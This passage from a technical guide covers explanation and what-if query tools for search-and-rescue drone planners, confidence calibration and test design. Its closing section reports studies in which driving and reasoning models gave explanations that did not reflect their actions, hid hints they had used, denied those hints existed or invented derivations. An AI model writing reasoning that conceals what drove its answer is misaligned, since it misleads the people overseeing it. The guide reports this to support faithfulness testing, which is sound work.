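*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports evidence of this. The researchers gave models contradictory reasons for the same scene, some calling for emergency braking and others for turning or hard acceleration. The models produced nearly identical paths whenever they also had camera images or the record of the car's movement. The reasons had no measurable influence on one model, Alpamayo 1.5, in any version of the test.

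*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes the opposite result for the same model on another benchmark, VLADriveBench. In a driving simulator, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shaped its actions, while that of another model, ORION, did not. The results may differ because the two benchmarks altered the text in different ways or used different scenes. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, a buyer can't assume that a model's text explains its actions just because the model writes the text first.

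A network can also encode information without using it to choose an action. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites research in which driving planners barely changed their output when their images were badly corrupted, but reacted strongly to changes in the car's reported speed. If such a planner brakes and its text explanation mentions a pedestrian, the pedestrian may be there without being the reason it braked.

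Written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, so some designs move it into the network's internal numbers. That may keep the performance, but it removes the text, and *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* leaves open how to verify that the faster model still reasons the same way.

A drone team that uses such a model should record the model's inputs and version, along with the path and any text it produces. The team should treat the text as an after-the-fact explanation until tests show that changing the reasoning changes the path.

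### When a language model only words the answer

A language model can also do the much smaller job of putting reasons into readable English after other software has found them. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues built such a system for a task in which a person and a robot inspect the cases of solid-state drives. It stores facts about each run in an *ontology*, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate. It then uses logical rules to compare the runs by cost, duration and number of tasks, and to classify each as typical or atypical. The system produces an accurate but long-winded text of the comparison, which a language model shortens.

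Using automatic measures, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues found that the rewritten explanations were shorter, scored better on a readability formula, and scored as close in meaning to the originals. A similarity score is a weak safeguard for the drone supervisor, because a sentence that loses the word "not" may still score highly. For example, "Drone 4 has enough battery" and "Drone 4 does not have enough battery" share almost all their words.

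Restricting the language model to wording explanations also doesn't stop it from repeating false reasons it receives. In the HEXAR experiment, the model that combined the explainers' answers was instructed only to select the relevant information. Many of its false statements came from the planning explainer, another language model, which had reported faults that didn't exist.

The drone team may not need a language model, because only a limited number of factors can lead the planner to rank one route above another. Explanations from fixed templates, such as "[Place]: no search on record", can't include made-up reasons, and engineers can check every template before the search. Love, Andriella and Alenyà mention a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of robot failures less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones. A language model would be more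 useful after the search, when the supervisor has time to ask unusual questions and check the answers against the log.

If the team does use a language model during the search, the software should compare each answer with the decision record before displaying it. If the answer mentions a number, place or drone that isn't in the record, the software should use the template instead. This check would catch an invented battery level but not a missing "not", so the template should supply the decisive facts and the model should write only the connecting words.

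A language model might also interpret the supervisor's spoken questions, but it may pick the wrong foil. The answer should therefore begin by stating the comparison, as in "Ravine instead of ridge: no search of the ravine on record; ridge 70 per cent covered." If she meant to ask why the planner chose Drone 2 instead of Drone 4, she can see at once that the software has answered a different question.

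## Building what-if queries and confidence estimates

Software can answer "Why the ravine?" by looking up the planner's recorded reasons, but it has to compute the answer to "What happens if Drone 2 stays on the ridge?" because that hasn't happened. It usually does this by running a planner or a simulator on a copy of the current situation. What it needs for the computation depends on what the question changes.

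| The question changes | Example | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's order | What if Drone 2 stays on the ridge? | The planner, with the order added as a constraint |
| The world | What if the wind rises to 12 metres per second? | A model of how wind affects flying times and batteries |
| Another party's action | What if the helicopter crew flies up the valley? | A model of what the crew might do and how the drones would react |

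Questions about orders are usually the easiest, since the planner already works with the drones' abilities and limits. Questions about the helicopter are the hardest, because someone has to model the choices of people the planner doesn't control. A team that builds only the tool for orders shouldn't let the supervisor use it to ask about the helicopter.

### Adding a constraint and planning again

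In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) developed a method for questions about orders. They began by showing 15 people plans for three scenarios and collecting their questions. Of the 168 questions, 151 were contrastive questions about a particular choice in the plan. Most commonly, in 75 questions, people asked why the plan included some action at all. In another 35, they asked why it used one action instead of another.

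Their method, *model restriction*, treats the foil as a constraint on the plan:

1. The user picks a type of question and fills in the details, such as the action and the time.
2. The software adds the matching constraint to a copy of the planning model.
3. The original planner solves the restricted problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid under the original model.
5. The screen shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and the differences highlighted.
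6. The user accepts one of the plans or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets. Jerry moves both, and the plan takes 20.003 minutes. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. To force this action into the plan, the software adds a marker that only the action can set, and makes the marker part of the goal. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer than the original.

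For the drones, the constraint would be "Drone 2 stays on the ridge until it has finished there." The planner's best alternative for covering the ravine is then to send a drone at 15:20, after a battery change. The supervisor learns what would happen if she refused the proposal, but not why the planner made it. For that she still needs the planner's recorded reasons, for example from a goal-plan tree.

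Adding a constraint can only remove plans from consideration, so the best plan with the constraint can't be better than the best plan without it. If the supervisor's alternative is better on the planner's own measure, the planner missed a better plan the first time. The software should display this prominently, because it is a good reason to reject the planner's original proposal.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the user had in mind. When Krarup and colleagues forced Tom to set up a shelf that nobody needed, the planner had him set it up, go back and carry on as before, in a plan that took 23.004 minutes. When they also required the action to contribute to the goal, the plan grew to 29.003 minutes. If the supervisor asks, "What if Drone 4 searches the ravine?", a loosely worded constraint might let the planner send Drone 4 over the edge of the ravine for ten seconds.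 The constraint needs to state how much ground the drone must cover.

The method doesn't suit questions about the weather. A restricted plan has to be valid under the original model, but a plan for a strong wind may not be valid in the wind that model assumes. The software has to change the wind in the copy of the model instead, and check the new plan against that copy.

### Simulating what other people might do

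Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with situations where the outcome depends on several parties. Their method, CEMA, explains the decisions of a simulated self-driving car. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. CEMA finds the reasons in three steps:

1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
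2. From there, it simulates 100 ways events could have unfolded. Each time, it draws the other vehicles' destinations and paths at random from a set of predictions, and the car's planner responds.
3. It compares the simulations in which the car changed lanes with those in which it didn't.

The comparison yields two kinds of reason. CEMA finds what the car gained by comparing average results, such as journey time and collisions, between the two groups. Here the main gain was a shorter journey. CEMA finds what prompted the lane change by fitting a simple statistical model that predicts it from facts about the other vehicles, such as "slower than the car" or "decelerating". The facts with the most weight become the reasons. In this case, the other vehicle had cut in and was slowing down to turn right.

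CEMA can use the same simulations to answer what-if questions about other drivers. It samples possible futures, finds one in which the other vehicle does what the user asked about, and reports what the car does in it. In another scenario, the car merges early because a vehicle has stopped to let it in. When asked what would happen if that vehicle went straight on, CEMA answers that the car would slow down and give way.

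CEMA can answer such a question only if the behaviour appears in the sample, but the driving system sometimes gives possible behaviours a probability close to zero. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore raise the probabilities of rare behaviours by replacing each probability *p* with (*p* + *α*) / (1 + *dα*), where *d* is the number of possible behaviours and *α* is set to 0.1. Suppose a helicopter crew has three options with probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0. The adjustment changes these to about 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08, so all three should appear among 100 simulations.

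The reasons CEMA found agreed with expert explanations in all four driving scenarios. CEMA still found the main reasons when Gyevnar and colleagues added vehicles, up to 20 in one scenario, and the ranking of reasons changed little when they used fewer simulations or much vaguer predictions. But the expert explanations came from an earlier paper on the same driving system, and two of that paper's authors also worked on CEMA. The researchers coded each question by hand, so the tests didn't cover misunderstood questions.

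A ranking of reasons is more likely than a forecast to be right when the model's predictions are poor. In the helicopter question, the supervisor asks when Drone 2 would have to leave the valley. If the model sets the helicopter's speed at half the real value, the predicted time will be wrong even if the software correctly identifies the helicopter as the reason for leaving.

### Planning with quantities that change continuously

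The warehouse robots' actions have fixed durations, but a drone's battery drains continuously, at a rate that depends on the wind. Engineers call a system that combines separate choices with continuously changing quantities a *hybrid system*. Sarwar's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, extends the method of adding a constraint and planning again to cover such systems. It handles eight types of question, including why an action doesn't come later, why the plan isn't shorter, and why a particular sequence of actions appears in it.

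In the thesis's main example, a car has to travel at least 30 units of distance within 50 units of time and end at rest. The planner can raise or lower the acceleration one step at a time, while speed and distance change continuously. The original plan takes 32 units of time. When a constraint forced one action to happen later, the planner found a plan with the same number of actions that took 14 fewer units of time, revealing that the original plan was poor. When the constraint ruled out lowering the acceleration, no plan existed because the car could not stop.

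It is often hard to tell whether no plan exists or the planner has just failed to find one. Sarwar gave three planners an hour for each question. On one version of the car problem, one of them ran out of time on three questions. The other two found plans for two of these and reported that the third had none. So if a drone planner runs out of time, the supervisor should see "No plan found in 3 seconds", not "Impossible".

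No general procedure can determine whether a hybrid system has a valid plan, but software can sometimes prove that no plan exists up to a certain length. Sarwar does this by slightly loosening every condition in the model, for example by 0.01. The loosened system can do anything the real system can, so if it has no plan of ten steps or fewer, neither does the real one. Finding a plan in the loosened system doesn't prove that the real system has one, because the plan may depend on the loosened conditions.

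A supervisor will also want to know what makes a plan impossible. For some problems, Sarwar looks for a set of constraints that can't all hold at once but would stop conflicting if any one were dropped. For a drone, the set might be "search for 15 minutes, land with 20 per cent charge, wind at 12 metres per second". Since the supervisor can't change the wind, she could shorten the search.

### Turning simulations into a probability

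A what-if answer usually gives one predicted outcome, such as "Drone 2 lands at 14:50." If the software simulates the flight many times with slightly different winds, batteries and delays, it can also estimate how likely a result is. The estimate is the share of simulated flights that end that way. If Drone 2 finishes the ravine in 800 of 1,000 simulated flights, the estimated probability is 80 per cent.

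More flights make the estimate more precise. For a probability *p* estimated from *n* flights, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 80 per cent, the margin is about 8 percentage points with 100 flights and 2.5 with 1,000. A hundred simulations may be enough to rank reasons, as CEMA does, but are too few to distinguish a probability of 80 per cent from one of 75.

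Simulating more flights makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulator underestimates how quickly cold drains a battery, the estimate will still be wrong after a million simulated flights. Finding such errors requires comparing the stated probabilities with what happens on real flights.

A team that reuses CEMA's simulations for confidence reports could also misstate the risks, because CEMA deliberately simulates rare behaviours more often than they are likely to happen. In the helicopter example, the option with a probability of 2 per cent made up 9 per cent of the adjusted sample. If that option forces a drone to turn back, the simulations would exaggerate the risk of turning back. The team should run separate simulations with the original probabilities, or weight each simulated flight to undo the adjustment.

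### Machine self-confidence

A probability of success covers only part of what an operator might want to know about the system's fitness for a task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes *factorized machine self-confidence*, in which an autonomous system assesses five factors separately. "Self-confidence" here means a set of calculations about the software's own decision-making.

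| Factor | What it measures | Low when, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet a stated standard | Drone 2 will probably run short of battery. |
| Solver quality | How good the planner's solutions are compared with those of a trusted planner | The planner has one second for a problem that needs a minute. |
| Model quality | Whether the model and data fit the situation | Sleet affects the cameras in ways nobody modelled. |
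| Alignment | Whether the planner's goals match the user's | The planner maximises ground covered, but the supervisor cares most about the stream. |
| Past experience | How the system has done on similar tasks | The drones have never searched a forest. |

The method applies mainly to planners that use a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The planner chooses actions to maximise the expected total reward, *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

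To assess outcomes, the software simulates the task repeatedly and compares the results with a standard that a person sets. Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a doughnut delivery truck that must avoid a motorcycle gang. The truck loses 100 points for each time step before it arrives, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 on arrival. Ignoring the discount factor *γ*, a delivery that takes 4 steps scores 600 and one that takes 12 steps scores −200. If the standard is a score of at least zero, the slower delivery fails even though the truck arrives. A dispatcher who cares only about arrival needs a different standard, and would get a different confidence figure from the same simulations.

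Solver quality matters because planners with little time take shortcuts, such as looking only a few steps ahead. Running a better planner each time for comparison would use up the time the shortcut saves. To avoid this, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) proposes training neural networks to predict the average and spread of a trusted planner's rewards on a given task. The software then compares this prediction with simulated results from the planner in use. In one experiment, the trusted planner looked eight steps ahead and the planners under assessment looked three steps and one step ahead.

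According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), the software can calculate the framework's factors from information it already has after setting up and solving the task. An earlier approach needed experts to assign confidence values in advance to every scenario the system might meet, which is impractical for a search where the wind, batteries and terrain keep changing.

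The separate factors improve on the single "Planner confidence: 92 per cent" that the drone team rejected, because a low value gives the supervisor some idea of what to check. But they wouldn't yet expose a gap in the planner's search record. Outcome assessment can't reveal one, because the simulations use the same record. Model quality is the factor that should fall, but Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. For the other three factors, they discuss the difficulties and suggest research directions.

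Model quality may also be the hardest factor to calculate. Israelsen and colleagues point out that designers have to build every system on assumptions, and that competence often drops sharply when one fails. Software can check an assumption its designers wrote down, such as a temperature range for the battery, but an assumption nobody noticed making is much harder to check. For now, the drone team should use outcome assessment for specific events, such as finishing the ravine, and display the age and source of the search record beside the result.

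### Connecting the query to a working system

The what-if software needs the live system's data but must never be able to control the drones. If it added "Drone 2 stays on the ridge" to the live planner's constraints and crashed before removing it, the drone would obey an order that nobody gave. The software should work on a copy of the data and have no access to the radio link. It should also have its own processor, or a fixed share of one, so that a difficult question can't delay a collision warning. Each answer should show the time of its data, because a copy from 14:25 may be misleading by 14:29.

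The query should use the same planner as the drones, with the same version and settings. Krarup and colleagues designed their software as a wrapper around an existing planner partly for this reason. If an engineer changes the drones' wind limit but forgets to change the query's copy, the supervisor will get wrong answers on windy days. To guard against this, the ground station can compare version numbers and settings at start-up and disable the query if they differ.

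The same planner can produce different plans if it has less time. If it spends 30 seconds on its own proposal and 3 seconds on the supervisor's alternative, it will tend to make the alternative look worse than it is, so the team can give both the same time limit. The team can also save the plan behind each answer, so that if the supervisor gives the order, the drone flies that plan instead of a new one. The software would first have to check that the saved plan still works, since the battery and wind will have changed a little.

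The drone team requires at least 99 in 100 answers within 3 seconds. Krarup and colleagues tested ten random questions of each of seven types on 12 benchmark problems. The median extra planning time was below 4 seconds for every problem, but planning for one question took 117 seconds longer than making the original plan. The planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. The drone team therefore can't rely on planning from scratch after each question. Every route proposal raises the question of what happens if the operator refuses it, so the planner can work out that answer in advance and send it with the proposal. For other questions, the software can keep the best plan it has found after 3 seconds and label it provisional.

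Some questions should get no prediction at all. If the engineers have tested the battery model only in winds up to 15 metres per second, the software should decline a question about 20. It should also decline questions about the helicopter if nobody has modelled the crew's behaviour. The supervisor needs to be able to distinguish three messages:

- **"No plan exists."** The software has proved that the order is impossible under its model, so she should change the order.
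- **"No plan found in 3 seconds."** The order may be possible, and she can wait or ask a simpler question.
- **"Outside the tested range."** The software has no reliable basis for an answer, and waiting won't help.

### The wind query worked through

Suppose it is 14:26, the wind is 6 metres per second, and the planner has proposed that Drone 2 enter the ravine at 14:30. Before accepting, the supervisor asks, "What if the wind rises to 12 metres per second?" The what-if requirement drafted earlier permits only questions about orders, so the team would first have to add wind to the list and write a separate accuracy test for it. The figures are invented.

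The drone will enter the ravine with 64 per cent of its charge. It flies at 18 metres per second through the air and uses 2 per cent of its charge per minute on the way home. Searching uses 2 per cent per minute in the present wind and 2.6 per cent in the stronger wind. The planner accepts only routes that should leave at least 24 per cent on landing, made up of a 20 per cent reserve and 4 per cent for errors in the forecast.

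The direct way home is 3.6 kilometres, straight into the wind. In the current wind, the drone would cover the ground at 18 − 6 = 12 metres per second and get home in 5 minutes. If the wind doubled to 12 metres per second, the drone's ground speed would fall to 6 metres per second and the flight would take 10 minutes, so it would need twice the charge.

The software then makes two calculations. It simulates the old route in the stronger wind, to show what would happen if nobody changed the plan. It also runs the planner with the stronger wind, to find the route it would propose instead. The new route home follows the valley and is longer, at 4.8 kilometres, but more sheltered. The headwind there is only 8 metres per second, so the flight takes 8 minutes. The software simulates each case 1,000 times, varying the wind's direction, the battery's condition and the time the drone spends over possible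 sightings.

| | Old route, wind at 6 | Old route, wind at 12 | New route, wind at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the ravine | 14:30 to 14:45 | 14:30 to 14:45 | 14:30 to 14:39 |
| Way home | Direct, 5 minutes | Direct, 10 minutes | Valley, 8 minutes |
| Charge used searching | 30% | 39% | 23.4% |
| Charge used flying home | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Expected charge on landing | 24% | 5% | 24.6% |
| Simulated flights that get home | 1,000 of 1,000 | 840 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
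| Simulated flights that land with at least 20% | 910 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 |

On the old route, the probability of return falls to 84 per cent, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. On the new route, there were no failures in 1,000 flights, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, so the screen should show "over 99 per cent" rather than "100 per cent". The chance that the drone keeps its full reserve is lower, at 82 per cent.

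The supervisor might see this:

*If the wind is 12 m/s from 14:30: the present route is unsafe (84% chance of return, 5% charge on landing). New route: search until 14:39, return by the valley, land at 14:47 with about 25% charge. Chance of return over 99%. Covers about 60% of the ravine. Above 12 m/s, Drone 2 turns back at once.*

The last sentence is there because 12 metres per second is the drone's wind limit. The drone keeps searching at 12 but turns for home at 12.1. An answer for a single wind speed would hide this change, so the software should also check values slightly above and below the one in the question.

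The answer also doesn't include the chance that the wind will rise. If the forecast puts that chance at 30 per cent and the wind otherwise stays at 6, the probability that Drone 2 gets home on the old route is about 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.95. At that rate, she would lose a drone about once in every 20 such flights. She can avoid most of that risk by accepting the proposal on condition that the drone switches to the valley route if the wind picks up. Since the drone might then have only nine minutes in the ravine, she can tell it to start with the part where the hiker is most likely to be.

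## Checking that the answers match the system's behaviour

A what-if answer is a prediction, so a tester can check it by creating the condition and watching what the system does. The test needs no operators, and a script can run most of it in simulation overnight.

Suppose the drone team lets the supervisor ask what a drone would do if it lost its radio link. A tester could check the answer for Drone 2 as follows:

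1. Put the drone in a known state, such as over the ravine with 50 per cent charge.
2. Ask the question and save the answer. Here it is "Climb to 80 metres, wait 30 seconds, then fly home by the valley."
3. Cut the link.
4. Compare the flight with the saved answer, using a definition of agreement fixed in advance. For routes, the team's requirement allows 50 metres and one minute.

The tester should also repeat some trials without asking anything. If the drone behaves differently in those, the query software is interfering with the planner.

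The Department of Defense recommends giving testers their own interface for creating such conditions, with controls to alter sensor readings and inject software faults. It cautions that injected conditions may not capture the complexity of the real world. For example, a drone behind a ridge may lose and regain its link every few seconds, which a switch that simply cuts the link doesn't reproduce. The team therefore also needs some real flights, for which the department suggests *runtime assurance*, separate software that monitors the drone and takes over if it does something unsafe.

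Farrell and colleagues describe a similar problem with a drone that inspects underground mines. If it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land safely. The engineers combined laboratory work with a simulator that models mines and the people in them.

### Errors about the drone and errors about the world

When a prediction fails, the tester needs to know whether the software mispredicted the system's own choice or the conditions around it. Suppose the software predicted that Drone 2 would finish the ridge at 14:40, but the drone finished at 14:52. The query may have used an old copy of the planner and predicted a route the drone never took. Or the drone may have flown the predicted route into a stronger wind than forecast.

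To find out, the tester can ask the question again with the recorded wind and battery readings in place of the forecasts.

| Result of the replay | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| The answer is now right. | The forecast |
| The answer is still wrong, and the drone took a different route from the predicted one. | The query's copy of the planner or its settings |
| The answer is still wrong, though the drone took the predicted route. | The model of how the drone flies or uses its battery |

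The team can usually eliminate errors about the planner's choice, because it wrote the planner, but it can only reduce errors about the weather. It should report the two rates separately, since a combined error rate of 4 per cent could result from ordinary forecast error or a serious software fault. The requirement excludes trials in which the wind differed too much from the forecast, but the tester should replay those too, because they may contain wrong routes.

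Simulation is good at exposing errors about the planner's choice. But it can't expose an error about the world if the query and the test use the same simulator, because the predicted and simulated flights will both contain the error.

Because real flights are expensive, the team should choose the test conditions carefully. The Department of Defense recommends boundary search, in which software looks for conditions where a model's output changes rapidly. One such boundary for the drones is the wind limit of 12 metres per second, where a tiny change in wind speed switches the output from "keep searching" to "fly home". The search depends on a representative simulator, so it may miss a boundary that exists only in real weather.

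### How many trials

The drone team requires 95 per cent agreement, shown with 95 per cent confidence, so a query that is right only 95 per cent of the time should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

If the test allows no failures, such a query passes *n* trials with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first drops below 0.05 at 59 trials, where it is 0.0485. If the test allows one failure, the probability of passing is 0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which first drops below 0.05 at 93 trials. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

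| Agreement to show, with 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 59 |
| 95% | 1 | 93 |
| 95% | 4 | 181 |
| 99% | 0 | 299 |

The shortest test, which requires 59 trials without a failure, often rejects good software. A query that is right 99 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of passing it, compared with 76 per cent for the test with 93 trials and 96 per cent for the one with 181. When simulated trials cost almost nothing, a longer test is better for both buyer and supplier.

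The team has to choose the test before the trials begin. Suppose a query fails once in 59 trials, and the supplier asks to continue to 93 because the longer test allows one failure. If the team allows this, a query that is right only 95 per cent of the time has about a 7.5 per cent chance of passing, instead of about 5 per cent.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. Fifty-nine questions asked during one flight on a calm afternoon share the same wind, battery and software state, so they may provide little more evidence than one trial. The Department of Defense suggests using software to randomly vary the weather, terrain and sensor noise, but warns that badly chosen ranges for these conditions can bias the results.

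### Weak classes behind a good average

Suppose the team runs 300 trials, and the query is right on 283 of 285 routine questions and 9 of 15 questions about a lost link. Its overall accuracy is 97.3 per cent (292 of 300), which is high enough to pass at 95 per cent confidence. But its accuracy on lost links is only 60 per cent, and with so few trials the true figure could be anywhere from about 32 to 84 per cent. When the link is lost, the supervisor also can't correct the drone if the answer turns out to be wrong.

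The published benchmark *CausalDriveBench* shows the same effect. The driving model Orion answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly overall. It scored 78 per cent on questions about objects that did not affect the car's behaviour, but only 30 per cent on questions about objects that did.

The team can fix this by listing the classes in advance and requiring each one to pass separately. Five classes with 181 trials each would need 905 trials, which is reasonable in simulation but not in the air. For real flights, the team could focus on the classes where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

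The reference answers need checking as well. *CausalDriveBench* reports an audit of a random sample of 365 of its 7,285 question-and-answer pairs, which found an error rate of 0.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.4 per cent). If 2 per cent of the answers in a tester's key were wrong, a perfect query would appear 98 per cent accurate and would probably fail a test that required 99 per cent accuracy.

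### Testing stated confidence

One flight can't show whether a forecast of "90 per cent" was right, because even with a correct forecast the mission would fail one time in ten. The tester has to collect many missions with the same forecast and count the successes. If 78 of 100 missions forecast at 90 per cent succeed, the gap is 12 percentage points. If the forecast were correct, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 100 would have 78 or fewer successes, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

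To summarise the gaps at different levels of confidence, testers use the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*s*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|

Here *N* is the total number of missions. For each group *b* of missions with similar forecasts, *n*ᵦ is the number of missions, *s*ᵦ is the share that succeeded, and *c*ᵦ is the average stated confidence. The formula averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight. Here is an invented set of results:

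| Stated confidence | Missions | Successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 (78%) | 12 points |
| 70% | 100 | 68 (68%) | 2 points |
| 50% | 50 | 27 (54%) | 4 points |

The calibration error is (100 × 12 + 100 × 2 + 50 × 4) / 250 = 6.4 points. This average does not show the 12-point gap at 90 per cent, where the supervisor is most likely to accept a proposal without checking it. It also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The team should therefore publish the whole table.

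Small groups of missions make the calibration error look larger than it is. With only ten missions in a group, a perfectly calibrated forecast of 90 per cent would differ from the observed rate by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance alone.

A low calibration error doesn't make a forecast useful either. In the table, 173 of the 250 missions succeeded, or 69.2 per cent. A forecast of 69.2 per cent for every mission would have a calibration error of zero, but it wouldn't help the supervisor tell a safe flight from a risky one. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and the ability to tell flights apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The constant forecast scores 0.213 and the forecasts in the table score 0.212, because overconfidence cancelled nearly all the benefit of telling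 safe flights from risky ones. Correcting the stated figures to 78, 68 and 54 per cent would improve the score to 0.205.

The outcomes have to come from real flights, but supervisors tend to reject proposals with low forecasts, so the record consists mostly of flights with high forecasts. The team can fly some of the rejected routes on a test range, where a failed mission doesn't delay help for a hiker.

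### Changing the reason to test an explanation

Explanations need a different test, because a correct prediction doesn't show why the system acts as it does. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their what-if method.

If Drone 3 turned back because the wind reached 14 metres per second and its limit is 12, it should have carried on in a wind of 11. A tester can load the recorded flight into the simulator, lower the wind and rerun the decision. She can then restore the wind and change something the explanation didn't cite, such as the number of thermal images in memory, and the drone should still turn back.

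An explanation that passes both parts is probably right about what the decision depended on. But the test can mislead in several ways:

- **A second sufficient reason.** Drone 3's battery may also have fallen below its limit. The drone then turns back even in a light wind, and a true explanation appears false. The tester has to change both conditions, separately and together.
- **Background conditions.** If she cuts the charge from 60 to 5 per cent, the drone will turn back whatever the wind. The battery matters, but that doesn't make the original explanation wrong. Contrastive explanations deliberately leave out factors that apply equally to both alternatives. For these, she should check that changing an uncited factor within its normal range doesn't alter the choice between the two.
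- **Impossible combinations.** If she lowers the average wind but leaves the gust readings at 14, the software may detect a faulty sensor and send the drone home for that reason.
- **Changes that are too small.** Lowering the wind from 14 to 13 leaves it above the limit, so nothing should happen. She should test just below and just above 12.
- **Reasons that move together.** If the drone reacts to gusts and the explanation cites average wind, lowering both will make the false explanation pass. She needs flights in which only one of them is high.

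The decision record can settle some of these cases because it shows which rule fired. Testers should also ask about events that never happened. In Winikoff's method, if the agent didn't do X, the correct reply to "Why did you do X?" is "I didn't." Software that gives a reason for a landing that never took place will probably give made-up reasons for real events too.

### What the tests find in learned models

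Researchers were testing explanations of learned models before those models could write out reasons. Many early explanations of image classifiers were *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports controlled experiments on such methods with four planted problems, including mislabelled training images, a misleading pattern in the data and a network whose weights had been reset. If a map hardly changes after the reset, it can't be showing what the network learned.

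Planted faults are still useful because the tester knows the right answer. The drone team could train a copy of its thermal classifier on images in which every person has a bright mark in one corner, then check whether the explanations show that the copy relies on the mark.

Models that write out their reasoning can be tested by editing that text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* does this with four driving models. The researchers let a model write its reasoning, replaced part of it (for example, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right"), and had the model plan a path from the edited version. Any edit might affect the model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. They also blanked each model's cameras, to compare the effect of that with the effect of the edits.

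In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless characters moved the path by an average of about 16 per cent of the camera effect, while changing the text's meaning moved it by only about 3 per cent. The text's content therefore made little difference to the path, although these models did need some text.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to content, with effects of 14 to 19 per cent. The researchers consider this weak, but they are comparing it with the effect of blanking every camera, which is an extreme change. In the strongest case, the edit moved the end of the path about 2 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. This result also bears on the earlier disagreement over whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* found no effect in an experiment on a single scene, but this experiment used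 349 driving events and deserves more weight. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) also reports that editing the text moves the path in the Alpamayo models.

The researchers also checked whether the unedited text described the car's actual path. When AutoVLA's text called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The measure is crude, since a small move to the left on a road that bends right might count as a contradiction. Even so, the two models have opposite weaknesses, so a buyer needs both tests. AutoVLA's text is a fairly good guide to the car's direction but has little influence on its path, while Alpamayo 1.5's text has some influence but is a poor guide.

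In a third experiment, the researchers edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. They also removed shadows, reflections and glare, because a red glow could still reveal a missing car. The models stopped mentioning the object, but the new path didn't always match the new reasoning. A tester who read only the text would have concluded that the explanations were working.

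A model's answers to what-if questions can also be a poor guide to how it drives. Across the 13 models in *CausalDriveBench*, accuracy on causal questions had almost no correlation with path errors in unaltered scenes (*r* = −0.1). Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and a comparison across models doesn't show whether each model's answers match its own path. When the question changed the scene, some models kept to the original path, while others swerved wildly or stopped by default.

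Making the path depend more strongly on the text isn't always an improvement. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, fewer than half of one driving model's reasoning texts match the scene. If such a model followed its text more closely, it would act on more false reasons. The researchers propose a control that weakens or strengthens the text's influence.

Other researchers try to make the explanations more accurate during training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports a human evaluation in which a driving model's explanations sounded plausible but could have little basis in the scene or little connection to the car's behaviour. Training with a critic that detects inconsistencies improved the match between explanations and behaviour. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), the training examples pair each path with reasons taken from the rule-based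 planner that produced it. Those reasons accurately describe the planner's choices, but a network trained on them might still learn to produce the text and the path separately. Models trained with either approach therefore still need the editing test.

### Hidden hints in language models

Researchers use a similar test on general language models. They add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is C, and see whether the model switches to C. If it does, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that when reasoning models used a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which the model wrote that there was no hint, although the hint had demonstrably changed its answer.

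The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes two other failures. Models sometimes invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. They also sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written reasoning, so the answer is right even though the explanation would lead to a wrong one.

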